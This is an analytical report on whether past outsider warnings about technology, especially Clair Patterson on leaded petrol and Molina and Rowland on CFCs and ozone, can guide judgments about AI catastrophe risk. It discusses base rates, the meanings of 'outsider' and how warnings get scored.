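# Past warnings about technology from outside the establishment, and what they say about AI risk

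## What counts as an outsider, a warning and a vindication

Several of the best-known warnings about technology came from people outside the companies, agencies and scientific fields responsible for judging its dangers. Some of these people were right. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, found that industry had spread lead across the planet, much of it from petrol, and governments eventually banned leaded petrol for cars. Others were wrong, or mostly wrong. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. An early warning is a public claim that a technology will cause serious harm, made before most of the experts responsible for judging the danger accept it.

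Artificial intelligence has led people to dispute the record of such warnings. Sceptics list predictions of doom that failed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) lists fears ranging from gas warfare after the First World War to terrorism, and in *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) compares the fear of AI to the famines Ehrlich predicted. People who warn about AI point instead to the ozone layer. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a petition with more than 300 prominent signatories, credit the 1987 ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, with averting a global catastrophe. *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology, covers the treaty's lessons for AI.

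AI risk here means the claim that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People often use the phrase more loosely. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, classes job losses and the concentration of power as observable risks, and a superintelligent system with the wrong goals as a speculative one. Only the speculative one fits the definition used here. The Global Call covers both kinds and more, including mass unemployment, engineered pandemics and the loss of meaningful human control, so you can't tell from a signature what the signer thinks about extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed it, and a year later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he called the constant talk of the end of the world absurd while insisting that AI already does harm.

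### Counting past warnings

Someone who answers a new warning with a list of old ones is using a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to predict how it will turn out. The base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a feature is among true warnings than among false ones.

Suppose a historian has found 100 past warnings and established that 20 were true and 80 false. The historian also notes which warners had measured a precursor, meaning a small, early sign of the harm.

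| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner had measured a precursor | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Warner had not | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate of true warnings is 20 in 100. Measured precursors appear in 60% of the true warnings (12 of 20) and 20% of the false ones (16 of 80), so the likelihood ratio is 3. Before considering precursors, the odds that a new warning is true are 1 to 4. If its author has measured a precursor, multiplying by 3 raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. This matches the table, where 12 of the 28 warnings with a measured precursor were true.

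Suppose the historian then finds that outsiders gave 10 of the 20 true warnings and 40 of the 80 false ones. Half of each group came from outsiders, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and knowing that a warning came from an outsider doesn't help the historian judge whether it is true. Stories about scorned outsiders who proved right nearly always leave out how many outsiders gave false warnings.

The example also helps to decide which cases belong in the class. If a sceptic adds 300 religious prophecies of doom, all false and none with a measured precursor, the base rate falls from 20% to 5%. But the chance that a warning *with* a precursor is true stays at 12 in 28, because none of the added cases had one. (The likelihood ratio rises to about 14, which exactly cancels the lower base rate.) So adding cases that lack the relevant features makes the record of warnings look worse without changing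 the answer for the case at hand. Will Petillo makes roughly this complaint in a passage contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, an online essay defending those who warn about AI. Petillo notes that most doomsday claims in history were religious and that few had the backing of many relevant experts. Petillo's own list of expert-backed claims, drawn up from memory, has only four entries, which is far too few to give a base rate.

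Nobody seems to have actually done the invented historian's work. An Effective Altruism Forum user, marcel2, asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of technological doom and found none. Even a complete dataset would not settle the matter for human extinction. Every extinction forecast whose date has passed was wrong, because otherwise nobody would be left to check it. Survivors will therefore always observe a base rate of zero, whether the dangers were trivial or severe.

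### Four senses of "outsider"

An outsider warns from outside the group that society treats as responsible for judging the hazard. An insider works in the field or organisation whose technology the warning concerns. The trouble is that "outside" can refer to at least four different boundaries:

- Discipline: the warner trained and works in a different field from the one that studies the hazard.
- Institution: the warner does not belong to the company, agency or committee that makes or oversees the technology.
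- Credentials: the warner lacks the degrees, posts or publications that experts expect of each other.
- Stake: the warner has no money, job or reputation riding on the technology.

The same person is often an outsider in one sense and an insider in another. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, who warned in 1974 that the gases called CFCs would damage the ozone layer, were insiders by credentials, as university chemists, but outsiders to the industry that made CFCs and newcomers to the study of the stratosphere. A government toxicologist has no stake in a pesticide but works at the centre of the institution that approves it.

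Lumping the senses of "outsider" together leads to bad arguments, because each bears on a different reason for trust. Discipline and credentials bear on competence. Institution bears on access, since an employee may have seen test results that nobody else has. A stake bears on motive, and can push either way. A chemist whose salary depends on lead has a reason to play down its danger. Recht suspects the opposite distortion in AI. He argues that the published scenarios of doom come from conversations with engineers and speeches by executives who want to build such machines. If he is right, the forecasts are closer to the industry's own plans than to independent warnings.

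Marcus takes the senses one at a time when he assesses Jacob Coxon. A former employee can reliably report his colleagues' fears without being an authority on whether they are justified. Coxon worked for about three years in all at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two leading AI companies, and said on television in 2026 that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus defends him against false claims about how long he worked at Anthropic, and thinks he is well placed to report what people at the two companies believe. He also thinks that part of what Coxon says is speculative and part is beyond his expertise.

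Credentials get more attention than they deserve in these disputes, perhaps because they are easy to check. When a claim spread that a particle collider would endanger the Earth, a contributor to the opinion site Project Syndicate complained that people online had argued about the credentials of those involved and hardly at all about whether the claim was correct.

The definition of an outsider also assumes that some group has the job of judging the hazard, and for a new technology there may be none. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) made this point about AI, comparing it with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA and its contractors had procedures for weighing an engineer's objection, though they used them badly. Price wrote that institutions with that authority did not yet exist for AI, and that the worried scientists included leading figures in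 the field.

### Who saw it and who said it

*Challenger* also illustrates that the person who first sees a hazard is often not the person who makes it public, a distinction that popular histories blur. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, wrote to his managers six months before the launch that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, he and four colleagues argued for hours against flying. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then gave way under pressure from NASA. Seven people died. Boisjoly was right, and he was an insider in all four senses, but his memo was not an early warning as defined above because the public heard of it only after the disaster.

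Insiders tend to warn in memos and meetings, while outsiders, who lack those channels, warn in books and newspapers. A list of famous public warnings will therefore contain too many outsiders. It will also miss most private warnings of disasters that never happened, because few people take an interest in those memos. For each historical case, it helps to ask separately who noticed the hazard, who told the public, and whether each was an insider or an outsider.

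### What can become of a warning

A warning can have one of five outcomes. The examples in the table are all about the same invented engineer, who warns that a dam has a widening crack, will burst within ten years and will drown the town below.

| Outcome | What the evidence must show | The dam |
|---|---|---|
| Vindicated | Measurement later confirmed the harm or its mechanism | The dam bursts, or inspectors find the crack widening as described |
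| Averted | The harm did not occur, and there is evidence that action prevented it | Inspectors find the crack, builders repair it, and the dam holds |
| False alarm | The hazard was absent or far smaller than the warner claimed | Inspectors drill into the wall and find it sound |
| Mixed | Some parts of the warning held up and others failed | The crack is real, but it leaks slowly and floods two fields |
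| Unresolved | The evidence does not yet decide | Ten years have not passed, or nobody has inspected |

A warning can count as both "vindicated" and "averted". Suppose an engineer warns that a crack in a dam threatens a town. If inspectors confirm the crack and builders then repair it, the engineer was right about the mechanism and the town escaped the harm.

In all five rows the dam can still be standing at the end of the decade, so the fact that nothing happened rules out very little by itself. A warning can look mistaken because people heeded it. This is called the preparedness paradox, and it still complicates arguments about the year 2000 computer problem. But the effort people made does not show that the warning was right, since people also spend money on hazards that do not exist. Redford and Bastida (2024), celebrating the ozone treaty, report that countries have phased out nearly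 99% of ozone-depleting substances. That figure shows that governments acted, but calling the harm averted also requires evidence that the substances were destroying ozone and that the damage would have grown without the treaty. The best evidence usually comes from a place that did not act, or from a precursor of the harm that worsened until people acted and then improved.

Regulators often use another pair of terms, "false negative" and "false positive", which can cause confusion. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a large collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency, uses "false negative" for a hazard that drew early warnings but no preventive action, and "false positive" for a hazard that governments regulated as a precaution and later found they need not have. Both terms describe mistakes in the government's response, so they exclude true warnings that governments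 acted on in time and baseless warnings that everyone ignored. The agency's finding that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, even if correct, therefore does not mean that most warnings are true, because it leaves out the baseless warnings that were ignored, which may be the largest group.

Whether a warning was true is a separate question from whether people were wise to act on it. Price's rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room admits many patients with harmless chest pain so as not to miss a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict an innocent one. Even if nine in ten of the emergency room's admissions turn out to be false alarms, the hospital was right to admit those patients.

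Warnings that come as probabilities are harder to score. Mueller complains that if AI has not wiped out humanity in ten years, those who put the chance at 10% will declare themselves 90% right. He has a point. Ten quiet years have a probability of 0.9 if the 10% forecast was correct and 1 if there was never any danger, so someone who began by giving each a 50% chance should still give the forecast about 47%. A flat prediction is much easier to test. Mueller quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. More than four decades without a nuclear war are strong evidence against that prediction. Probabilistic warnings are easier to test in groups. If twenty independent 10% forecasts are all sound, the chance that none of the events happens is only about 12%.

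Finally, a warning usually makes several claims at once, about a mechanism, the size of the harm and its date, and these can fail separately. Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing. It has risen from three and a half billion when he wrote to more than eight billion now, according to Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, a 2023 attack on AI warnings. But the mass famine he predicted did not follow, because harvests grew faster. In other cases the hazard is real but arrives decades late, or at a tenth of the predicted size. An error of date is forgivable in a warning about a slow process, but a warner who moves the date each time it passes is no longer making a claim that anyone can check. It is fairest to score each part against what the warner wrote at the time, rather than against later versions by admirers or critics.

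### The eight cases

This report compares warnings about AI with eight earlier ones: lead in petrol, CFCs and the ozone layer, global warming, the pesticide DDT, the population bomb, the year 2000 computer problem, the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, and the hazards of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. People cite these warnings in arguments about AI because they are famous. Their outcomes differed, and they left good records, including the original papers and books. Some of the warners were insiders. The recombinant DNA alarm came from the biologists doing the experiments, so it can help test claims about outsiders.

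The eight cases are not a random sample, so their proportions are not a base rate. Warnings become famous by being dramatically right or embarrassingly wrong, and people forget the dull false alarms. The European Environment Agency's collection has a similar limitation, because its editor, editorial team and advisers chose the topics, and most are hazards where action came too late. Eight cases are also too few for a useful likelihood ratio, since moving one case to another column could double or halve it. The cases can still refute a claim that contains "always" or "never", and they show in detail what each warner knew, whom they told, and what it took to find out who was right.

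## Clair Patterson and lead in petrol

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stops an engine from "knocking", the rattle made when fuel explodes in the cylinder instead of burning smoothly. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923 under the name Ethyl, with no mention of lead on the label. Workers in all three plants that made the additive soon began to go mad and die. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts between 13 and 15 deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. Workers called one plant the House of Butterflies, because poisoned men tried to brush imaginary insects off their arms. Some cities and states banned the fuel, according to the online account *Ethyl lead gas history*. The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and two weeks later the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a conference of industry, labour and public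 health experts on whether leaded petrol endangered the public.

### The 1925 conference

Everyone at the conference agreed that the deaths in the plants had to stop, and the companies promised to stop them, but participants disagreed about the exhaust. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and a leading authority on industrial poisons, pointed out that nobody could control conditions across a whole country the way a company might inside a factory. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, expected lead poisoning to develop so slowly that nearly every car would be burning the fuel before the public noticed. He asked for a law to prevent such a situation from arising again.

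Hamilton and Henderson were right, but they had almost no data, since hardly any cars had yet burned the fuel. Nriagu (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from government studies sponsored by the industry.

Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired to investigate the plant deaths, then said the companies would stop selling the fuel immediately if anyone could show that it or its exhaust was an actual hazard. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. A New York doctor proposed, without success, that the companies instead withhold the fuel until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

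Cumming appointed seven experts, who reported in January 1926 that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that widespread use might create conditions they had not studied, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause less obvious chronic disease. They wanted the research to continue, but the Public Health Service declined to fund it and took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay. Sales resumed that June. By the early 1970s American cars burned more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

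### Kehoe's rule and Kehoe's evidence

The historian Alan Loeb calls the principle that critics must first prove harm the "Kehoe rule". He points out that the rule suited the companies whether or not the lead was harmful. If it was harmless, they had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the proof would take decades, during which the public would bear the damage.

The New York doctor's alternative also had a fault. J. F. Cole, defending leaded petrol in 1975, rightly argued that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe, because it may have effects that no instrument yet detects. A regulator who demanded such proof would have to ban nearly everything. But Kehoe's rule could work only if independent researchers looked for harm, and for about forty years almost none did. The lead industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and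 paid all but one dollar a year of his salary. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. He described the laboratory as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

Kehoe first claimed that lead is a normal part of the human body. He had found it in the blood of factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead. When critics objected that the factory had contaminated those men too, he went to a village on the Mexican plateau, far from any industry, and found lead there as well. From long experiments on volunteers, he concluded that healthy adults excrete about as much lead as they take in. Finally, he argued that lead causes poisoning only above a threshold. He had never seen lead poisoning in an untreated patient with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood, and the average American had about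 25.

The threshold was a fair guide to the level at which a doctor would recognise lead poisoning, but the claim about what was normal was much weaker. The Mexican villagers cooked on lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had reported this, but he thought that old fat had sealed the glaze and that most of the extra lead came from soil. Needleman adds that the reagents, the instruments and even the air in Kehoe's laboratory contained lead. If two blood samples really contain 1 and 20 units of lead, and the laboratory accidentally adds 30 to each, the analyst reads 31 and 50 and concludes that nobody is free of lead and that people don't differ much.

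### A geochemist's wrong answers

Patterson found this kind of error in his own work while he was studying something else. At the University of Chicago in the late 1940s, he was learning to date zircons, which are pinhead-sized crystals. Uranium in a zircon decays into lead at a known rate, so the amounts of the two metals give the crystal's age. His fellow student George Tilton measured the uranium and Patterson measured the lead, in quantities a thousand times smaller than anyone had handled before. They practised on rock whose age they already knew, so they could calculate how much lead to expect, but Patterson kept getting the wrong amount. In *Duck Soup and Lead*, an interview that Caltech published after his death, Patterson (1997) recalled tracing the error to lead "coming from everywhere". In the longer transcript, he compared people to Pigpen, the boy in the *Peanuts* comic strip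 who trails a cloud of dirt, and said that the lead in one visitor's hair could contaminate a whole laboratory.

To get rid of the contamination, he built what he described as the first clean laboratory for this work. He moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1952, isolated the lead in an iron meteorite there, and used it to calculate that the Earth is about 4.6 billion years old.

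His supervisor, Harrison Brown, then persuaded oil companies to pay for a study of lead in ocean sediments, on the theory that it might help them find oil. The sediments showed how much dissolved lead had reached the sea before industry. By 1965, according to Caltech's *Lead*, a summary of Patterson's results in the institute's magazine, the world was producing about 100 times as much lead each year as rivers naturally carried to the oceans in solution. Patterson and his colleagues had also compared lead isotopes, variants of the metal whose proportions differ from one ore to another. Lead from the air of Los Angeles, petrol in San Diego and snow on a remote Californian mountain had the same proportions, which differed from those of lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times.

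### The argument of 1965

In 1965 the editor of *Archives of Environmental Health*, Katharine Boucot, invited Patterson to write an editorial. He sent a long paper, "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man". Kehoe, one of its reviewers, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication so that Patterson would display his faults in public.

Kehoe and others called the average level of lead in people of their own time "normal", and readers took this to mean natural and therefore harmless. Patterson started by replacing the word with two others, "typical" for the level people carried at the time and "natural" for the level they had carried before anyone smelted lead. He had no uncontaminated person to measure, so he had to work out the natural level indirectly.

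Patterson first estimated how much lead food naturally contained. He inferred this from calcium, strontium and barium, which move from rock into plants and animals in ways related to lead, and whose levels in living things industry had barely changed. His estimate was about 0.01 parts per million, compared with about 0.2 in American food in the 1960s. He made similar estimates for water and air, then multiplied each by the amount a person eats, drinks or breathes in a day and by the share of the lead that the body absorbs. The lungs absorb about 40% of the lead they take in, and the gut about 5% of the lead in food. The table gives his results in micrograms a day.

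| Source | Taken in, 1960s | Share absorbed | Absorbed, 1960s | Absorbed, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 400 | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Water | 10 | 10% | 1 | 0.05 |
| City air | 26 | 40% | 10 | 0.004 |
| Cigarettes, 30 a day | 24 | 40% | 10 | none |

By Patterson's figures, a smoker in a city took in only 12% more lead than a non-smoker in the country but absorbed nearly twice as much, about 41 micrograms a day compared with about 21. Kehoe had argued that controlling lead in the air could achieve little, because people took in more from food and drink. Patterson's figures showed that the air mattered a great deal for people in cities. The main source of lead in the air was petrol, which he estimated contributed about 100 times as much absorbable lead as coal ash and paint dust together.

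Patterson then estimated the body burden, the total lead a person stores, mostly in bone. He put it at about 2 milligrams for an adult in an uncontaminated world and 200 milligrams for a typical American. Assuming that blood lead rises in proportion, he estimated a natural level of 0.25 micrograms per decilitre, compared with a typical level of 25. So the average American, whom Kehoe considered safe, had 100 times the natural level of lead in their blood. Doctors recognised lead poisoning at 50 to 80 micrograms per decilitre, only two or three times the typical level.

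These figures were rough. Patterson estimated that people absorbed about 30 times the natural amount of lead, but if they kept the same share of it, they should have stored 30 times as much, rather than 100. He admitted that his estimates were not as strong as direct observation. Later work moved the ratio further from Kehoe's view. The Oxford Lead Symposium puts body burdens of the 1960s at 600 times those of pre-industrial people.

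Patterson then claimed that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", but his case for this was weaker. He reasoned that an organism responds to a poison by degrees and that classical lead poisoning is only the extreme end of the scale, so there had to be lesser damage that doctors failed to recognise. The argument was plausible, and he was right, but nobody had yet shown such damage in people with ordinary levels of lead.

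### Oceans and ice

Lead in the oceans was most concentrated near the surface and became scarce with depth. Strontium-90 and caesium-137, fallout from nuclear tests in the previous two decades, showed the same pattern. Barium, a related metal with little industrial use, showed nearly the opposite. The natural explanation was that the lead, like the fallout, had arrived recently from above.

Polar snow builds up in yearly layers that trap whatever is in the air, which gave Patterson something close to the direct observation he lacked. In the summer of 1965 he and his students cut blocks from a tunnel under the Greenland ice sheet, wearing plastic suits and using acid-washed steel tools. They also drove hundreds of kilometres through storms to sample recent snow far from any camp. His account appeared in the magazine *Scientist and Citizen* in April 1968. A copy survives in the Lead Industries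 Association's *"Scientist and Citizen" Publication Report on Lead* (1968), a mailing in which the trade body told its directors that the magazine issue was "misleading and extremely objectionable".

| Year of the Greenland snow | Micrograms of lead per ton |
|---|---|
| 1750 | 20 |
| 1860 | 50 |
| 1940 | 80 |
| 1950 | 120 |
| 1965 | 210 |

The amounts of sea salt and calcium in the same snow hardly changed over the two centuries, which rules out a general increase in dust or spray. Patterson also sampled Antarctica, where winds bring little of the northern hemisphere's pollution. The highest reading there was about equal to the lowest from Greenland, which came from ice of about 800 BC. The Greenland readings were somewhat scattered, which Patterson blamed on his own sampling. He had not known that lead varies with the season and had not mixed summer and winter snow evenly. But an error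 of that kind could hardly produce a tenfold rise.

In 1967 John Goldsmith and Alfred Hexter, of the California health department, found that people's blood lead rose predictably with the lead in the air they breathed, which ice samples could not show. They used a survey of three cities and some of Kehoe's own experimental data.

### The reaction

Patterson said that visitors from the Ethyl Corporation tried to "buy me out" by offering to fund research that would favour them, and that he replied with a lecture predicting the end of their business. According to Needleman, his long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and a large one with the American Petroleum Institute then ended, and some Caltech trustees pressed his department's chairman to dismiss him. Caltech kept him. Part of this account rests on a letter Patterson wrote to Needleman in 1992.

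In June 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart to a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, although traffic had grown. The early samples had come disproportionately from industrial sites, which may explain the fall. Patterson pointed to figures on the back of the page that Kehoe had quoted. They came from a separate national network and showed a rise in the same city. Muskie asked Kehoe whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level that caused poisoning. Kehoe answered that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

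At the hearing, Patterson mainly complained that the health agencies had studied city air jointly with the companies that sold the additive. He thought this violated the agencies' duty to the public.

In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency paid the National Research Council, an advisory body of the US National Academy of Sciences, to review airborne lead. The council's panel did not include Patterson or Goldsmith. A member of the Academy's staff told a reporter that people there considered Goldsmith and another critic, Harry Schroeder, potentially disruptive. Kehoe served as a consultant. A scientist from DuPont, which made the additive, drafted the section on lead's effects on adults. The panel reported in 1972 that there was no conclusive evidence that lead in air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre raised the level of lead in blood. The annual average in Cincinnati and Philadelphia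 was below that level, and in Los Angeles it was just above. The industry publicised the report as a clean bill of health.

When the council returned to the subject, Patterson sat on the committee, and its 1980 report included a chapter of his dissent. He criticised his colleagues for not stating that it was wrong to mine millions of tons of a poison and spread it where people live, and he called for an end to making any product that disperses lead.

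### What settled the matter

American policy changed before scientists had settled the question of harm. Car makers were about to fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so new cars would need unleaded petrol anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered cuts in the lead content of ordinary petrol on health grounds. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ended Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol in the United States, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without waiting for proof that harm had occurred.

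The evidence of harm came mainly from children. The industry had dismissed earlier studies for their weak methods, often with some justification. A blood test reveals only recent exposure, so a seven-year-old who had absorbed a lot of lead at two could look unexposed. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, avoided this problem by collecting milk teeth, which store lead for years, from first- and second-grade children in two towns near Boston. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979, he and his colleagues tested 58 children whose teeth held a lot of lead and 100 whose teeth held little. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for the low-lead group, and did worse on tests of attention and of understanding speech. The researchers checked 39 other variables, including the parents'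 education and IQ, and none explained the gap. Teachers who did not know the lead results also rated the classroom behaviour of 2,146 children, and they reported problems such as distractibility more often in children whose teeth contained more lead.

This was an observational study, so something nobody measured could have caused the difference between the two groups of children. In 1991 two psychologists accused Needleman of misconduct in selecting the children and analysing the data. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh cleared him the next year. Other researchers have since reached the same result independently. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies with 1,333 children and found that IQ fell by about four points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, levels far below Kehoe's threshold of 80. Each additional microgram lowered IQ more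 at these low levels than at higher ones.

The removal of lead from petrol tested Patterson's claim about where lead pollution came from. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by more than a third, in step with the amount refineries added to petrol. Needleman reports that the average for American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. Food companies were phasing out lead solder in cans over the same period, so petrol does not account for the whole drop. But lead also fell in the snow of Greenland, which has no tinned food industry. In 1991 Claude Boutron and colleagues reported that it had dropped more than sevenfold in about twenty years.

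Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Estimates of the remaining harm vary widely. The World Health Organization attributes about 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead, mostly from heart disease and stroke. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana (2023) estimated 5.5 million for 2019, because they also counted damage to the heart and arteries that does not come through raised blood pressure. Both totals cover lead from every source, and much of today's exposure comes from battery recycling, old paint and cookware rather than old exhaust. For petrol alone, Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Patterson's warning therefore proved right, but only the later part of the harm was averted,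 since American cars had already burned about six million tons of lead by 1985.

### What kind of outsider Patterson was

Patterson was an outsider to toxicology and medicine, and the toxicologists resented it. Kehoe's complaint had some merit where Patterson wrote about the body, since Patterson had no clinical evidence that ordinary levels of lead made anyone ill. But most of his argument concerned how much lead there was in air, water, food and ice, and where it had come from. These were questions of geochemistry, which he was better qualified to answer than Kehoe. His training had also taught him to ask what a quantity had been before people changed it, which few toxicologists had thought to ask about lead.

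Patterson was an outsider to the lead industry and the health agencies, although the Public Health Service and oil companies had funded his research. He had an insider's credentials, including a doctorate, a post at Caltech and a famous result, and a medical journal published his paper after review. He had no financial stake in lead, and his oil funding gave him a reason to keep quiet.

Hamilton and Henderson were public health insiders who gave their warnings forty years before Patterson. They lost because Kehoe's rule required measurements that nobody could yet make, and because the government then left the measuring to the industry. Patterson had better instruments, and at first his funding did not depend on what he found about petrol.

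## CFCs and the ozone layer

General Motors, where leaded petrol began, also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the same engineer, Thomas Midgley, led both projects. CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Earlier refrigerators used gases that could burn, explode or poison people when they leaked. CFCs did none of this because they react with almost nothing. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators and air conditioners from the 1930s, and later in spray cans, foam and industrial solvents. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, puts the output of the two main CFCs at about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 and more than 800,000 in 1974. Most of this output ended up in the air.

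### Lovelock's measurements

James Lovelock, a British scientist who worked independently of any university, had invented a detector that could find CFCs at one part per trillion in air. He wanted to use the gases to trace the wind. Factories in the northern hemisphere made nearly all of them, so any CFCs in southern air would show how air crosses the equator. A British funding panel rejected his proposal because its members thought nobody could measure such tiny amounts, least of all with a home-made instrument. Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica in 1971 anyway and found CFCs along the whole route.

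He concluded that nothing in the lower atmosphere was removing the gases and that they were accumulating. But in the 1973 paper reporting this, he and his co-authors wrote that the presence of CFCs constituted "no conceivable hazard". They were right if the only question was whether CFCs would poison people, since breathing a few parts per trillion of a non-toxic gas harms nobody. Schummer argues that many chemists of the time thought they knew everything about a compound once they knew its structure. CFCs have very simple structures, and no chemist yet thought of damage to the ozone layer as a property a compound could have.

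### The argument of 1974

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of air between roughly 15 and 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage living cells. Ultraviolet light from the sun splits ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms, and a single atom joins an O₂ molecule to make ozone (O₃). Sunlight also breaks ozone apart, and other reactions turn it back into ordinary oxygen. A substance that speeds up the destruction of ozone but not its formation will therefore thin the ozone layer.

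By the early 1970s several researchers were looking for such substances. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had proposed nitric oxide in 1970, and others feared that supersonic aircraft would release it directly into the stratosphere. Researchers had also considered chlorine, mainly because the planned space shuttle would emit some, but nobody had found a large source.

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, had spent his career on radioactive isotopes, and the US Atomic Energy Commission had funded his research since 1956. He later wrote in The Scientist's *Atmospheric Chemistry* that in 1973 he asked the commission to let him study what eventually happens to CFCs in the air. Mario Molina, a young Mexican chemist, joined him that autumn and took on the problem. Both men specialised in the speed of chemical reactions and knew little meteorology, so they were outsiders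 by discipline, much as the steam engineer Guy Callendar had been in climate science in the 1930s.

They finished in about four months and did no new experiments, because other people had already published every figure they needed. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, a short paper that *Nature* published in June 1974, made an argument with four steps:

1. CFCs build up in the lower atmosphere. Sunlight, rain and chemical reactions there hardly affect them, so a molecule lasts between 40 and 150 years.
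2. The only important way out is upwards. The gas drifts slowly into the stratosphere, where it meets ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground. The light breaks up the molecule and frees a chlorine atom (Cl).
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO): Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

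If you add the two reactions together, the chlorine cancels out, leaving O₃ + O → 2 O₂. The reactions use up an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that could have formed another. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react with the next ozone molecule.

A chlorine atom temporarily stops destroying ozone when it reacts with something else, such as methane, and gets locked up in a harmless compound. It stops for good when that compound drifts down to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out. If an atom has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving for good in each cycle, it will go through 10,000 cycles on average. Lecture notes from Columbia University put the number of ozone molecules destroyed per chlorine atom at about 10,000, and other common estimates are ten times higher. A few parts per trillion of a gas could therefore matter to the whole stratosphere.

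The warning was also urgent because the first two steps were slow. If a CFC has a lifetime of 100 years, about 60% of the gas now in the air will still be there 50 years after emissions end. Molina and Rowland therefore expected ozone loss to continue for a long time even if production stopped at once. In 1975 they estimated that CFCs had removed about 1% of the world's ozone, and would remove 15 or 20% if emissions continued indefinitely at the same rate.

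### The response

Rowland gave a press conference at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in September 1974. Newspapers and television covered the story, and he and Molina later testified to Congress. Makers and users of CFCs set up a committee on atmospheric science, which disputed all four steps and blamed volcanoes for any loss of ozone. Volcanoes emit a great deal of chlorine, but in a form that dissolves in water, so rain removes most of it before it gets near the stratosphere.

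Du Pont, the largest American manufacturer of CFCs, promised repeatedly from 1974 to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they were harmful. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925. Schummer thinks the argument over what counted as credible was partly a way to delay. With CFCs, though, researchers whom the industry did not control began collecting the evidence.

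Molina and Rowland also fared better in official reviews than Clair Patterson had. They were left off the early panels so that others could judge their theory independently. A task force of federal agencies and two National Academy of Sciences committees then largely supported the theory. The task force argued in 1975 that the government need not wait for decisive proof.

Rowland still faced a backlash for speaking out. For roughly a decade, few American chemistry departments or companies invited him to lecture, and *Aerosol Age*, a trade magazine for the spray-can industry, suggested that the Soviet secret service might be behind the campaign against CFCs. Histories often call the dispute the "Ozone War". Schummer considers this an exaggeration because most of the counter-arguments were scientifically poor and few people heard them.

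In December 1978 the United States banned CFCs in spray cans, except for uses the government considered essential. Canada, Sweden, Denmark and Norway soon had bans too. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up, since pump sprays were older than CFCs and many Americans had already stopped buying the cans. Manufacturers kept using the gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and production outside the United States was still growing in the early 1980s.

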